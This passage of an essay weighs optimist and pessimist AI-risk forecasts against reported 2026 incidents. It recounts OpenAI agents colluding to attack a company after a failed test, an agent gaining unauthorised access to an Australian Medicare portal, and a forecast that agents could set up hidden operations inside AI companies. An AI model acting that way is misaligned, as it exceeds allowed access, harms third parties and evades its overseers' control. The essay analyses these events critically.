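None of the writers in the table appears to have publicly withdrawn a claim because of these events. Amodei asked for a slowdown, but his earlier essay did not argue that alignment was easy. Arvind Narayanan now stresses that full self-improvement could break his framework, which is a change of emphasis rather than a retraction.

Another optimist, Prakash Narayanan, has explained why the attack doesn't move him. He is a former investment banker (not the Princeton computer scientist) who comments on AI for nearly 60,000 followers on X. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he said he expects recursive self-improvement within a year, but put the chance of doom by 2050 at "probably 0%", or 5% at the high end. When Shapira asked him to imagine an incident far more shocking than the one at Hugging Face, he answered that he already expects much crazier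 things to happen and still rules out the death of all humans.

His main reason is that AI is a "multiplayer game", in which competition and the cost of data centres will stop any single AI from dominating the future. Cost does limit speed, but the July attack fits poorly with the argument about competition. OpenAI had set up its agents as separate players, yet they pooled their work as soon as they could communicate. This may be because most of them ran on the same model, and rival companies' AIs might behave differently.

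He once put e/acc in his profile but removed it in less than a year. He had read more of the movement's philosophy and disliked its enthusiasm for replacing humans and what he calls the fascism attached to it. His decision had nothing to do with the attack. He still wants AI to arrive sooner.

Korman (2026) makes a more substantial case against alarm in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*. He considers an incident on 18 June in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox. The government says it has no evidence that the agent saw anyone's health records. Korman thinks the real danger from AI is mundane, and that a fixation on superintelligence makes it worse. In his view, people who define superintelligence as an AI that can get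 past any security make it uncontrollable by definition, and then conclude that only alignment can save anyone.

He is right that a definition can't show that such an AI will exist, and a company that takes 12 weeks to report a break-in has problems that can be explained without a theory of superintelligence. But poor security explains only how the agents reached other people's computers, not why hundreds of them decided to attack a company after hitting a dead end in a test. OpenAI needs to fix both its security and the agents' motives, and stronger security would give it more time to work on the motives.

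### How the pessimists' forecasts did

The *AI 2027* team published dated predictions and later graded them. They judged that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their story, and by July 2026 they put the figure nearer 75%. By the table's standard, the timetable is contradicted, because AI advanced more slowly than the story said. The timetable was still much closer to the actual pace than a forecast of stagnation would have been.

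The story came out in April 2025 and has superintelligence by December 2027, 32 months later. If AI kept progressing at 65% of the forecast speed, those 32 months would become about 49, and superintelligence would arrive in May 2029. At 75%, they would become about 43, and it would arrive in November 2028. The pace may not stay constant, and the team chose and graded the measures themselves. The grades are also weak evidence about the story's ending, since a forecaster can be roughly right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

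Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is that a mature AI is vanishingly unlikely to share human preferences, however people train it. This is too vague to score because they don't say how to recognise a mature AI before it is too late, and today's well-behaved chatbots don't count as mature.

Since the attack, Cotra has said that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier. Nobody has a scale for that, so this claim is also too vague to test. At the end of August 2026, she wrote that within six months the leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company without its permission. This claim is more useful because somebody could test for that ability in February 2027. One commenter doubted that most routes to a takeover would be open so soon, and another pointed out that her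 date applied only to the first step.
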